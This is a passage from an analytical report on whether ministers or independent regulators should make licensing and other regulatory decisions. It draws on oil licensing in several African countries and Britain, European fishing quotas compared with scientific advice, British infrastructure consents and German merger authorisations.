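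During Angola's long civil war, the government concentrated its experts in the state oil company, Sonangol, which awarded licences, set policy and supervised the foreign companies that did the drilling. Sonangol kept those companies' costs down and brought the state a large share of the revenue. But it answered to the president's circle and hardly at all to the public, and Heller and Marcel cite Human Rights Watch's findings of immense corruption. The arrangement also depended on who was president. José Eduardo dos Santos put his daughter in charge of Sonangol in 2016. His successor dismissed her the next year and moved licensing to a new agency in 2019.

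Ghana, which also relied on its state company, scored 4 out of 5 for technical and economic performance but only 2 for accountability. Liberia's state company scored 2 for technical and economic performance. It licensed large areas of seabed to companies with little money or experience, and Liberia went more than 25 years without a new well. Liberia's auditor general found that the state company had also paid the legislature nearly $120,000 in "lobbying fees", which he called bribery.

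Heller and Marcel conclude that countries with few experts have done better technically when they concentrated those experts in the state company, though this often weakened accountability. They call leaving regulation to a ministry the path of least resistance, and think it is unlikely to succeed where the administration is weak. A shortage of experts is therefore a reason to keep them together, but not necessarily to put a minister in charge of them.

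Some countries may do better to separate the functions later. Brazil's state company, Petrobras, dominated the country's oil for more than 40 years before the government created an independent agency in 1997. By then Brazil had a capable civil service, an experienced oil industry and a democratic government. Algeria tried a similar reform in 2005 with weaker institutions, and many executives of its state company saw the reform as a rejection of their achievements. Heller and Marcel add that geology affects how much oil a country finds far more than any of these arrangements do, which makes it hard to judge an institution by that measure.

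### Five new African producers

Ghana, Kenya, Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda all adopted some version of the Norwegian model after making large discoveries. Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan studied the results for the OECD in *Assessing the Impact of the Oil Governance Agenda on Africa's New Producers* (2021). The study covers 2006 to 2019 and draws on 30 to 50 interviews in each country. It scores the ministry's policy work, the regulator and the state company each at 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the necessary ability was absent, partial or present.

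| Country | Ministry's policy work | Regulator | State oil company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mozambique | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tanzania | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uganda | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hickey and Mohan conclude that the reforms were as likely to damage a country's ability to govern its oil as to improve it. Performance held up or improved only where a capable organisation already existed. They accept that the scores are somewhat subjective, and a low score can mean different things. Uganda's state company scored 0 mainly because it was new and the country had not started producing oil, whereas political interference had weakened Kenya's.

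Kenya also shows how separation can give rival politicians new institutions to fight over. Its president and deputy president led competing factions. The law gave oil regulation to an energy regulator that the deputy's faction controlled, so the president refused to fund the work. A new petroleum ministry had no clear authority over either the regulator or the state company. Hickey and Mohan advise governments to delay separation where experts are scarce and politicians are badly divided.

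These results are only indirect evidence about who should award licences. All five governments created or strengthened regulators, but in each country a minister or the government as a whole still approved the main contracts with oil companies. The study therefore compares ways of supporting and supervising a decision that politicians kept for themselves.

In *The politics of governing oil effectively*, Hickey, Abdulai and colleagues found that Uganda, which they call semi-authoritarian, seemed to govern its oil somewhat more in the national interest than democratic Ghana did. The comparison gives little reason to assume that more democratic countries manage oil better, though it dates from before Uganda's new institutions were fully working.

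### Uganda's fight over clause 9

Uganda's parliament came close to taking licensing away from the minister. In 2012 the government introduced a petroleum bill that would create a regulator, the Petroleum Authority of Uganda, but clause 9 let the energy minister grant and revoke licences. Many members, including some in the ruling party, were suspicious of this. A year earlier, members had accused three ministers of taking bribes from an oil company. The ministers and the company denied it.

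In November 2012 Uganda's parliament amended clause 9 of the petroleum bill to give the power over licences to the petroleum authority instead of the minister. The government then moved to reopen the clause, and the sitting ended in uproar. President Yoweri Museveni pressed his party's members to support the original text, and on 7 December they restored the minister's power by 149 votes to 39. About half of the members did not vote. Under the law that followed in 2013, the authority advises on licences and the minister decides. Hickey and Mohan write that campaigners and members of parliament won some important concessions but failed to change the level of executive control.

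The government's defenders had a democratic argument, since parliament can question a minister but has less power over appointed officials. The timing also fits Moe's theory, because Museveni had won re-election easily in 2011 and had little reason to protect oil policy from a successor.

The minister kept the power to decide, but the ministry's policy directorate lost most of its best-trained staff to the new bodies. The new authority could hire quickly and pay well. This explains much of why Uganda's regulator scored 1 and its ministry scored 0. In the policy-conflict model, such a minister has more to lose by ignoring the regulator's advice, because the ministry can no longer check it properly.

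### Nigeria's president and regulator disagree

Nigeria's Petroleum Act of 1969 gave the minister wide discretion to grant and revoke licences. In 1998 the petroleum minister, Dan Etete, awarded a valuable offshore block to a company called Malabu. An English judge later found that Etete had a substantial interest in the company.

The Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 replaced that law and created the Nigerian Upstream Petroleum Regulatory Commission. The minister still grants licences and approves their transfer, but acts on the commission's recommendation. The commission also largely designs the process that leads to the minister's decision, because it writes the rules for licensing rounds, in which companies bid for new areas. Its latest changes to those rules took effect in March 2026 and affect how companies qualify to bid as a group and how much their guarantees must be worth, according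 to the law firm Tope Adebayo LP's *Newsletter On The Petroleum Licensing Round (Amendment) Regulations, 2026*.

A large sale soon tested this arrangement. In February 2022 ExxonMobil agreed to sell its shallow-water business in Nigeria to a local company, Seplat, for about $1.28 billion. The state oil company, NNPC, ExxonMobil's partner in the fields, claimed the right to buy the business first. The commission refused to approve the sale. On 8 August President Muhammadu Buhari, who was also petroleum minister, announced that he had approved it. The commission's chief executive, Gbenga Komolafe, replied the same day that the refusal still stood. Two days later the president's spokesman said that Buhari supported the commission, and blamed poor coordination between agencies.

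A regulator had publicly contradicted a head of state and won, though it is unclear whether this was a victory for independence, because the refusal also suited NNPC. The disagreement became visible because the law gave each side a formal role in the decision. If the president alone had held the power to decide, he could have approved the sale in August without anyone outside government knowing that the experts objected.

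The dispute delayed the sale, which Buhari's successor approved in October 2024. It closed that December, almost three years after the companies had signed. The commission did not always get its way. In October 2024 it rejected Shell's sale of its onshore business to a group of mostly local companies, but the government approved that sale two months later.

### Namibia's bill to move licensing to the presidency

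Namibia has made large offshore discoveries and hopes to produce its first oil around 2030. Its 1991 petroleum law gives the energy minister control of licensing. A bill before parliament would transfer day-to-day licensing to the director-general of an Upstream Petroleum Unit in the Office of the President. The president would gain authority over royalties, and the minister would keep general policy on mines and energy.

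In the Namibian Sun's *Ministerial oil control risks 'delays, political pressure'*, Namibian energy lawyer Shakwa Nyambe defends the bill, which he compares with reforms in Ghana and Nigeria. He argues that ministerial control worked while there was little exploration, but will cause delays and make investors suspect political influence as the industry grows. He says a technical expert would decide more objectively, and the presidency could coordinate matters such as revenue, the environment and foreign relations.

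Those countries are a poor comparison, because both set up regulators as separate statutory bodies, outside the president's office. allAfrica's *Parliament Fears 'Power Vacuum' in Petroleum Bill* (2026) reports that Michael Mulunga, an opposition member of parliament, argued that an official whom the president can dismiss without cause is "a political staffer". The bill would take licensing away from a minister and bring it closer to the president, a more powerful politician.

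It may also make licensing decisions harder to question. Namibian ministers answer questions in parliament, but the president does not routinely do so. *Petroleum Bill Amendments Progress to Committee Stage*, on allAfrica, reports that the unit would have to report to parliament twice a year. *Build Strong Institutions, Not Empires*, an opinion article on allAfrica, notes that the president has immunity from prosecution while in office. It also cites the Fishrot scandal, in which prosecutors accuse former ministers of taking bribes for fishing quotas. That case is as much a warning about giving broad discretion to ministers as about giving it to a president.

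In August 2026 the cabinet approved a policy that makes the new unit the regulator of local content, meaning the jobs and contracts that oil companies must give to Namibians. A March 2025 draft had given this role to the ministry and promised an autonomous regulator later, according to allAfrica's *Presidency Takes Control of Petroleum Local Content* (2026).

The bill passed its second reading on 20 October 2026, a week after opposition members walked out of the debate, according to Channel Africa's *Namibia's disputed petroleum bill clears second reading in parliament*. This vote approves a bill only in principle. *Petroleum Bill isn't law yet* (Cloete, 2026) explains that the bill still needs a committee stage, a third reading, the approval of the upper house and the president's signature. Late in October the energy minister, Modestus Amutse, said he hoped parliament would finish with the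 bill by the end of the year.

### Britain gives licensing to a regulator

Britain, by contrast, moved licensing decisions away from ministers. A government department had awarded oil and gas licences since the state took ownership of petroleum in 1934. In 2014 a review by Sir Ian Wood, a Scottish oil businessman, found that light regulation no longer suited the North Sea, where production was falling and costs were high. The unit responsible had fewer than 60 staff and limited powers, according to the energy department's *Oil & Gas Authority Review 2019* (BEIS, 2020). In October 2016 the new Oil and Gas Authority announced that its chief executive now made the decisions on exploration and production that ministers had previously made.

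The new regulator had more staff and could fine companies or revoke their licences. An industry levy was expected to provide £26.4 million in 2019–20, or about 87 per cent of its income. Companies told the government's reviewers that the regulator was more capable than the old unit, and some preferred dealing with an independent regulator.

The authority's legal independence was weaker than its statutory protections suggest, because it is also a company and the energy secretary owns its only share. Parliament allowed ministers to give the authority directions only within limits, and generally in public. Under the company's articles, however, the energy secretary can instruct its directors on any matter and remove any of them, without the same limits or publicity. A senior official from the department sits on the board. Some interviewees told BEIS that the authority felt more closely managed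 than the department's other established bodies.

Ministers could give up decisions on individual licences more easily because parliament had already settled the main policy question. The law required the authority to maximise the economic recovery of Britain's offshore oil and gas. This resembles the division of monetary policy between the government and the Bank of England, but it works less well once the parties disagree about the goal. In 2023 a Conservative government introduced a bill to make the authority, by then called the North Sea Transition Authority, invite applications for new licences every year. The bill lapsed when the prime minister called an election, which Labour won after promising not to issue licences for new fields.

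The energy secretary also kept important environmental decisions, including whether to accept the environmental assessment of a new field, how the field would affect protected habitats, and whether to approve plans to dismantle old platforms. The department's own specialist officials do the technical work. The authority cannot consent to a new field until the energy secretary has agreed to the environmental assessment. This is almost the reverse of Australia's offshore system, where ministers grant the titles and an independent regulator judges the environmental plans.

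The energy secretary's part of the decision has determined the outcome for the most contested recent fields. The department rejected Shell's plan for the Jackdaw gas field in October 2021, then accepted a revised version in June 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices. Rosebank, a large oil field west of Shetland, received consent in September 2023. Neither field's environmental assessment included the emissions from burning the fuel. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled, in a case about an oil well in Surrey, that such assessments must include them. The new Labour government stopped defending the two consents, and in January 2025 a Scottish court ruled them unlawful. The companies could continue some work but could not produce oil or gas without new consents, so the energy secretary had to decide again.

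### Ownership, revenue and the risk of corruption

The best argument for letting ministers keep oil licensing decisions is that the state owns the oil. If the state owned the copper under Eskmoor's valley, a licence would sell part of it, and voters could reasonably expect an elected government to answer for the price. This argument supports letting ministers decide whether to open an area for drilling and what share of the proceeds the public should get. It is a much weaker reason for ministers to choose among qualified bidders, which a regulator can do by applying published criteria. In Britain, the state owns the oil but ministers let another body award the licences.

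Ministers also want to stay in control because of the sums involved. Uganda has about 1.4 billion barrels of recoverable oil. At $60 a barrel, each percentage point of royalty would be worth about $840 million over the life of the fields. A government that depends on this money has a legitimate interest in the terms and timing of production, and some governments take strong measures to protect that interest. Israel's, for example, exempted gas companies from competition law. But royalties can be set in legislation, which parliament can debate. A minister who negotiates them separately with each company has more favours to offer, so the coalition-building model predicts that ministers will want to keep control of licensing.

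Governments have good reason to delay transferring power to a weak agency, but the ministry is often weak too. Uganda's regulator became stronger than the ministry that still made the decisions. Where the only experts work for the state oil company, as in Angola, moving licensing to the minister may mean losing their expertise without making anyone more accountable.

The record on corruption does not clearly favour any one kind of decision-maker. Malabu got its block from a minister, but Liberia's state company paid legislators, and Angola's corruption flourished around a company that regulated the whole industry. All three cases involved wide discretion that few outsiders could check. Ministers can also cause delay by leaving applications undecided, but dividing a decision between two bodies can slow it down too, as Seplat found.

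Individual cases are useful for showing how such things happen. The votes in Uganda show that the government had to fight its own members to keep control of licensing, and the exchange in Nigeria shows that a legal duty to consult a regulator can make a president back down. But these cases cannot show how often this happens, or what would have happened if someone else had held the power. Researchers and journalists also tend to study countries where something went wrong, so hundreds of routine licences are left out of the comparison.

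For a country with few experts and a history of bribery, the safest changes may be those that limit discretion no matter who signs the licence, such as open bidding and published contracts. These measures still depend on enforcement. Ghana's law requires competitive bidding, but Hickey and Mohan report that its government ignored the rule in 2018.

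## How often ministers depart from expert advice: fishing quotas and infrastructure consents

To find out how often ministers overrule their experts, researchers need a long run of similar decisions, each with a published recommendation. Fishing quotas in Europe and large construction projects in Britain both provide this, and in both fields the law reserves the decision for ministers.

### How scientists and ministers set a fishing quota

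The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, assesses the main commercial fish stocks of the north-east Atlantic and advises how many tonnes boats should catch. Where it has good data, it aims for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support year after year, and it applies more cautious rules to stocks it knows less about. The European Commission consults the fishing industry and environmental groups, negotiates with countries such as Norway, and proposes catch limits. EU fisheries ministers then meet in private for about three days and set the legally binding limits.

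Each country gets a fixed share of each limit, based on its historical catches. A minister who wants more fish for their own country's boats must therefore persuade the other ministers to raise the limit for everyone, or make a deal with another country.

Suppose scientists advise a limit of 10,000 tonnes for a stock of hake, and ministers set 12,000. The excess is 2,000 tonnes, or 20 per cent of the advice. To average across many stocks, *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) divides the total excess by the total tonnage advised. If ministers also allowed 2,000 tonnes of a small stock for which the advice was 1,000, the excess on that stock would be 100 per cent, but on both stocks together it would be 3,000 tonnes out of 11,000, or 27 per cent. This method can include stocks for which scientists advise no fishing, where any quota would be infinitely above the advice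 in percentage terms. It counts a quota below the advice as zero excess, so a low quota for one stock does not offset an excess on another.

### The European Union's record

Carpenter and colleagues collected about 3,000 decisions on catch limits from 2001 to 2015, or about 200 a year, covering 47 species. They could compare roughly half of the decisions with ICES advice. Ministers exceeded the advice in about seven cases out of ten. On average the excess was 20 per cent, or 471,490 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2015, but the share of limits set above the advice hardly changed.

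| Country | Average excess over advice, 2001–2015 (%) | Average excess (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 37 | 53,367 |
| Portugal | 37 | 15,892 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 43,401 |
| Ireland | 24 | 38,297 |
| Germany | 22 | 30,626 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 77,077 |
| France | 18 | 33,775 |
| Sweden | 18 | 32,538 |
| Denmark | 17 | 89,943 |
| Belgium | 16 | 2,849 |
| Poland | 14 | 20,116 |
| Latvia | 14 | 9,655 |
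| Lithuania | 14 | 3,100 |
| Estonia | 12 | 8,209 |
| Finland | 10 | 11,473 |

A country's figure in this table depends on which stocks its boats fish, so it does not directly measure how hard its minister pushed for higher limits. Each country's share of a stock is fixed, so every country that fishes the same stock has the same percentage excess on it. Spain's figure is high because Spanish boats fish stocks whose limits ministers set well above the advice. Carpenter and colleagues think the countries that gained most probably lobbied for the higher limits, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify it while the meetings are secret. The ranking also changes. According to LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016), Ireland and Spain had the largest excesses in 2016, at 26 and 24 per cent, but the following year Belgium and the Netherlands were ahead of Ireland.

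Countries with large excesses also tended to be those that would have had to make the deepest cuts to follow the advice. This link is partly automatic, which weakens it as evidence that ministers ignore advice calling for deep cuts. If the advice for the hake stock is 10,000 tonnes every year and ministers set 12,000 every year, the advice will seem to call for a 17 per cent cut each time, because ministers did not make the cut the year before. An older study by Biais, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. It found that between 1984 and 1992 ministers followed the advice well only when it called for small changes.

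The New Economics Foundation (2017), a British think tank that campaigns on fishing policy, produced the most recent of these European counts. It found that limits for the Atlantic were 6 per cent above the advice in 2017, down from 13 per cent in 2016. Ministers exceeded the advice on 76 limits, by more than 217,000 tonnes in total. These figures are a poor guide to what ministers do now, because EU law gave them until 2020 to bring fishing of all stocks to sustainable levels.

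### Britain's quotas since it left the European Union

Britain now negotiates its shared catch limits with the EU, Norway and other coastal states, and government scientists check the results. In *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) examined 79 limits for 2026 and found that 31 were in line with ICES advice and 46 were not. They could not score the other two. The number in line with the advice rose from 27 in 2020 to 36 in both 2024 and 2025, then fell to 31 in 2026.

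Of the 46 limits that failed Gilmour and Bell's test, 26 were higher than the scientific advice. The other 20 were within the advice but failed because boats had repeatedly caught more than scientists recommended, or because the countries involved had not agreed how to share the fish. The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, nevertheless reported that British quotas "exceeded scientific recommendations in 58% of cases". The figure is 33 per cent if only the limits set above the advice are counted.

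Even some of the 26 departures from the advice are marginal. Negotiators set the limit for sole in the western Channel at exactly the level ICES advised, but they also let boats catch 3 per cent of it, about 36 tonnes, in a neighbouring area. As a result, the limits for both areas counted as departures. The departure on pollack was more substantial. ICES advised a total catch of 3,310 tonnes, including fish caught by anglers. Negotiators set aside 993 tonnes for anglers and gave the rest to commercial boats, although anglers had recently caught about 1,559 tonnes a year. If they catch that much again, the total catch will be about 17 per cent above the advice.

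The same scientists found that 47 per cent of limits passed where ICES could advise on maximum sustainable yield, but only 15 per cent where it had to use its rules for stocks with less data. This may be because ministers find uncertain advice easier to set aside, but the figures do not establish that, since they include limits that failed because of past overfishing.

### Why a quota may exceed the advice

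Fishing boats often catch several species in the same net. If scientists advise a zero catch of cod and ministers set a quota of zero, boats that cannot avoid cod may have to stop fishing for haddock. Negotiators call this a choke, and they set small quotas for cod caught by accident to prevent it. World Fishing reports that avoiding such closures was one of the social and economic considerations in the agreement between Britain and the EU for 2026. The parties to the talks with Norway agreed to look beyond the advice for single stocks where relevant, according to the Scottish Government's *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks*.

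These are legitimate reasons for a minister to reach a different figure from a biologist, who advises on the fish and not on a port's income. But a minister can also use them to excuse almost any quota. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, said the arguments over quotas were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

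Ministers sometimes accept unwelcome advice. The Scottish Government's *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom* records that ICES advised a catch of no more than 60,167 tonnes of saithe in the North Sea and west of Scotland for 2026, 24 per cent less than it had advised for 2025. The agreed limits did not exceed the 2026 advice.

### Australia's fisheries authority

In Australia a statutory regulator, the Australian Fisheries Management Authority, sets the catch limits for federal fisheries, which are generally those more than three nautical miles from the coast. The authority began work in 1992 and takes advice from groups of scientists, fishers and others before setting the limits. The fisheries minister approves its management plans but does not set the yearly quotas. Since 2007 a published government policy has specified how large a stock the authority should aim for and how much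 risk of depletion it may accept.

The authority's independence did not prevent overfishing. In December 2005 the minister, Ian Macdonald, used a power reserved for exceptional circumstances to direct the authority to stop overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks. In this case the minister wanted more caution than the authority had shown. The authority may have been lenient because the fishing companies had captured it, and the minister was able to correct that leniency.

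Australia is only partly comparable with Europe. Most of its federal stocks are not shared with a dozen other countries, so the authority seldom has to balance one country's cod quota against another's mackerel quota. Where Australia does share a stock, as with southern bluefin tuna, governments still negotiate the overall limit. The authority's scientific advisers also work within its own committees, so there is no separate recommendation, like that of ICES, to compare with the final quota. Australia's experience shows that a regulator can set quotas, but it can't be used to estimate how far European quotas would fall if a regulator set them.

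### The Infrastructure Planning Commission

Britain briefly took decisions on its largest construction projects away from ministers. The planning inquiry for a fifth terminal at Heathrow had lasted almost four years, and much of the argument at such inquiries was about whether the country needed the project at all. The Labour government responded with the *Planning Act 2008*. Ministers would publish national policy statements on the need for infrastructure such as power stations, roads and ports, and a new Infrastructure Planning Commission would then examine each project and decide whether to approve it. Where no policy statement was in force, the commission could only advise. The Canadian expert panel proposed a similar arrangement for pipelines nine years later.

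The system opened for energy and transport projects on 1 March 2010 (Local Government Lawyer, *Four years of Planning Act 2008 applications*, 2014). Two months later Labour lost power. The new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats argued that ministers answerable to parliament, rather than an unelected body, should take decisions of such importance, and said it would keep the fast timetable. Parliament abolished the commission in the Localism Act of 2011, which also gave the House of Commons a vote on national policy statements. Final decisions passed to ministers on 1 April 2012.

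The commission had decided only one application, approving a waste incinerator in Bedfordshire, so nobody can compare its record with that of ministers. Its staff moved to the Planning Inspectorate, a government agency whose inspectors still examine each project. They have six months to do this and three months to write a report. The minister then has three months to decide. Under the original Act the commission would have decided within the first nine months, so the minister's decision can add three months even when it is on time.

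### How often ministers reject inspectors' recommendations

In 2018 Drax, an energy company, applied to build gas-fired units at its power station in Yorkshire. The inspectors recommended refusal in July 2019. The minister approved the project in October, according to a judgment published by The National Archives. The table lists ten cases since 2012 in which the minister did the opposite of what the inspectors recommended.

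| Project | Year of minister's decision | Inspectors' recommendation | Minister's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mynydd y Gwynt wind farm | 2015 | Approve | Refuse |
| East Midlands Gateway freight terminal | 2016 | Refuse | Approve |
| Drax gas units | 2019 | Refuse | Approve |
| Manston Airport | 2020 | Refuse | Approve |
| Stonehenge road tunnel | 2020 | Refuse | Approve |
| Hornsea Three offshore wind farm | 2020 | Refuse | Approve |
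| Aquind electricity cable | 2022 | Approve | Refuse |
| Sizewell C nuclear power station | 2022 | Refuse, unless issues including water supply were settled | Approve |
| Sunnica solar farm | 2024 | Refuse | Approve |
| Luton Airport expansion | 2025 | Refuse | Approve |

Ministers had decided about 135 projects by the spring of 2024. *How many major economic infrastructure project decisions have been taken* (2026), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, counts 45 under the present government by 9 October 2026. The ten reversals in the table are between 5 and 6 per cent of these roughly 180 decisions. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the table covers only prominent cases.

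Ministers disagree with inspectors on particular points much more often. When a minister approved a bypass at Newark in October 2025 and agreed with the inspectors on every issue, a planning lawyer joked in TLT's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 21* (2025) that this "could be a first".

Eight of the ten reversals favoured building. In 2025 the lawyer had the impression that ministers were approving every project, including those that inspectors had advised them to refuse. Both main parties have done this, so the pattern does not depend on one government's support for development. Like the fishing quotas, it broadly fits the idea that ministers prefer decisions with early gains and later harm. But the motive is not always short-term. The main obstacle to Hornsea Three was harm to protected wildlife, including seabirds, while much of its benefit lies in decades of low-carbon electricity.

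The Stonehenge tunnel raises a different concern because the state was judging its own project, as it was with Canada's Trans Mountain pipeline. National Highways, the company that wanted to build the tunnel, belongs to the government, and the transport secretary who approved the tunnel was responsible for the roads budget.

### Delay on the minister's desk

Cavendish, a consultancy that advises developers, counted the delays for *Dither and delay*, an article on the Nuclear Industry Association's website. It divided the projects into the first 70, which entered the system between July 2011 and June 2017, and the next 65.

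| | First 70 projects | Next 65 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Minister decided in less than three months | 67% | 34% |
| Minister took longer than three months | 10% | 38% |
| Average time from acceptance of the application to decision | About 505 days | About four months longer |

Eight of the later projects waited more than a year beyond the minister's deadline, whereas the inspectors seldom missed theirs. Cavendish blames "political manoeuvring" but also mentions turnover, as six ministers had been responsible for major energy decisions since the 2019 election. The Stonehenge tunnel took longest, at 1,701 days, partly because the minister overruled the inspectors and a court quashed that first approval in 2021. Another minister approved the tunnel again in 2023, and a new government cancelled it a year later.

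The time ministers take to decide explains only some of the slowdown. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Delivering net zero, climate resilience and growth* found that the time needed to obtain consent had risen from 2.6 years to 4.2 years since 2012, and that legal challenges had become much more frequent. An independent commission with the final say would have faced those challenges too.

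### What a departure from advice means

A minister who departs from advice is not necessarily wrong, because the disagreement may be about values, and inspectors also make mistakes. When inspectors examined a proposed gas store at Preesall in Lancashire, they used an approach that nobody had debated at the examination, and the minister adopted it in refusing consent. Local Government Lawyer's *Legal challenges to DCOs* reports that the developer won in court and received consent the second time. The minister made the error in *AQUIND Limited v Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, where Lieven (2023) set aside his refusal of a cable that the inspectors had supported.

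Agreement also does not prove that the minister deferred to the experts. Suppose the Mines Authority has doubts about Eskmoor's pit but knows that the minister wants it. The authority may recommend approval with strict conditions because it expects that, if it recommended refusal, the minister would approve the pit without them. A researcher would record this as agreement, although the minister had in effect decided the outcome before the authority wrote its report. Advisers could also ask for a deeper cut in a quota than they think necessary, because they expect ministers to restore part of it.

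Some advice leaves the minister a choice. Francis Taylor Building's *A47 Wansford to Sutton Development Consent Order Granted* describes a road scheme that the inspectors recommended refusing in some circumstances and approving in others. The minister rejected the basis for these options and approved the road. At Gatwick, the inspectors opposed the airport's expansion as proposed but set out changes that would make it acceptable, and in 2025 the minister approved an amended version. Whether this counts as a departure depends on whether a researcher compares the decision with the inspectors' opposition to the original plan or with the changes they set out.

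### The value of publishing the advice

Ministers find it harder to depart from expert advice when it is published, even if they are legally free to do so. In December 2025 the British government told parliament that it had accepted catch limits above ICES's headline advice for 18 stocks in its talks with the EU, and promised a full assessment, according to the website Parallel Parliament (2025). The assessment, by Gilmour and Bell, appeared the following April and lists 19 such limits from the same talks, so anyone could check that the government's figure was about right. Without the published advice, the public would have known only that the quotas were worth around £430 million.

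Publishing the advice seems to embarrass ministers without stopping them from exceeding it, but how much it restrains them is harder to say. The average amount by which EU quotas exceeded the advice fell by more than three-quarters between 2001 and 2015, while both were public. But the law also changed, and some stocks recovered, which made the advice easier to follow. In Britain, despite a yearly assessment of catch limits, the number that passed fell in 2026.

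Expert advice probably makes it easier to hold ministers to account for construction projects than for fishing quotas. An inspector's report concerns one project, and a minister must sign a letter that explains any disagreement. Recent letters deal mainly with the points on which the minister disagrees with the inspectors, adds something or has consulted further, which makes departures easier to find. Ministers negotiate fishing quotas in private, and no single minister has to explain the result. To be useful for this, advice also has to address the same question that the minister decides, but scientists assess stocks by one set of sea areas while ministers set quotas by another. Carpenter and colleagues formally asked the Commission how it converts one into the other, without success, and had to make their own assumptions.

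## How often ministers use powers to direct or overrule a regulator

A minister who sets fishing quotas or approves tunnels has to decide every case, so can depart from expert advice without taking an extra step. An override is harder to use, because the regulator's decision stands unless the minister acts. Records from competition law, natural resources and central banking show that ministers seldom override regulators, and some never have. How often ministers use a power is a poor guide to its effect on the regulator, although defenders of these powers often conclude from their rare use that they are harmless.

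### Germany's ministerial authorisation of mergers

Germany's Federal Cartel Office prohibits mergers that would significantly impede effective competition, and by law it may consider only competition. Since 1973, companies whose merger it has prohibited have been able to ask the economy minister for a ministerial authorisation. The minister may grant one if the merger's benefits to the whole economy outweigh the harm to competition, or if an overriding public interest justifies the merger. The harm must not endanger the market economy itself.

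In a note for the OECD's *Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016), the German government says this procedure exists partly to protect the cartel office from political pressure. Companies and unions must take arguments about jobs or energy supply to the ministry instead. The minister generally has to accept the cartel office's findings on competition, and decides only whether other concerns matter more than competition.

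The companies normally have a month to apply. The Monopolies Commission, an independent panel that advises the government, publishes an opinion, and the ministry holds a public hearing. The minister must decide personally and is supposed to do so within four months. Ministers who might appear biased have to stand aside, and in 2002 and 2006 a senior official decided instead.

Companies made 22 applications between 1973 and 2016. These totals come from *Die Ministererlaubnis als Element der deutschen Wettbewerbsordnung* (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2018), which lists the commission's advice and the outcome for each application.

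| Monopolies Commission's advice | Minister approved | Minister refused | Companies withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, at least in part | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| None, because the companies withdrew first | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The German government calls the nine approvals proof that the power is exceptional. They are few compared with the roughly 45,000 mergers that the cartel office had reviewed, or even the 200 or so it had prohibited. But ministers approved nine of the 15 applications that companies pursued to the end. They departed from the commission's advice in five of those 15 cases, each time in the companies' favour. That rate is far higher than the 5 or 6 per cent for British infrastructure projects, partly because only contested mergers reach the German minister, whereas British ministers also decide many projects that hardly anyone opposes.

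Thirteen of the 22 applications claimed that the merger would save or create jobs. Budzinski and Stöhr are sceptical, because companies usually merge to cut costs, and studies of mergers tend to find that employment falls. They think an authorisation can make sense when society wants something that competition cannot deliver and knows what it will give up to get it, but they doubt that one minister, exposed to lobbying, is the right person to judge this.

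In 2002 the energy company E.ON wanted to take over Ruhrgas, Germany's main gas importer. The economy minister, Werner Müller, had once worked for one of E.ON's predecessors, so his state secretary, Alfred Tacke, decided in his place. Tacke approved the takeover against the Monopolies Commission's advice, partly to secure the supply of gas. A court in Düsseldorf suspended the approval because of procedural errors, and E.ON then settled with the competitors who had sued. In 2003 Müller became head of RAG, a coal and energy group in which E.ON was a major shareholder, and Tacke later became head of one of RAG's subsidiaries. These appointments do not prove that there was a bargain.

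### Edeka, Kaiser's Tengelmann and the reforms that followed

In 2015 Germany's cartel office prohibited Edeka, the country's largest grocery chain, from buying about 450 supermarkets from Kaiser's Tengelmann. The Monopolies Commission advised against overruling the office, but the economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, authorised the purchase in March 2016 on condition that Edeka protected jobs and collective wage agreements. The commission's chairman resigned in protest.

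Rewe, a rival chain that had also wanted the shops, challenged the authorisation in court along with other competitors. In July 2016 the Düsseldorf court suspended it. The court found that Gabriel had given the appearance of bias by holding confidential talks with the heads of Edeka and Tengelmann during the proceedings, and it doubted that collective labour rights were a public interest he could consider. It never gave a final ruling, because Rewe withdrew its case that December in return for some of the shops. Gabriel rejected the court's criticism and stayed in government, becoming foreign minister in January 2017.

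Parliament changed the procedure in 2017. Ministers must now give specific reasons for departing from the commission's advice, and an application generally fails if they have not decided within six months. Budzinski and Stöhr doubted that the duty to give reasons would change much, since ministers already explained how they had weighed the public interest. In August 2019 another minister, Peter Altmaier, approved a joint venture between the industrial bearing makers Miba and Zollern against the commission's advice.

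The 2017 law also made approvals harder to challenge, by allowing outsiders to sue only if an approval violated their own legal rights. A competitor that merely expects to lose business may not meet this test. The government now thinks the restriction went too far and proposes to remove it in a bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026). The bill would also give the Monopolies Commission a right to explain its opinion at the public hearing, and limit the cartel office's president to a single eight-year term. Parliament first debated the bill on 24 September 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (2026).

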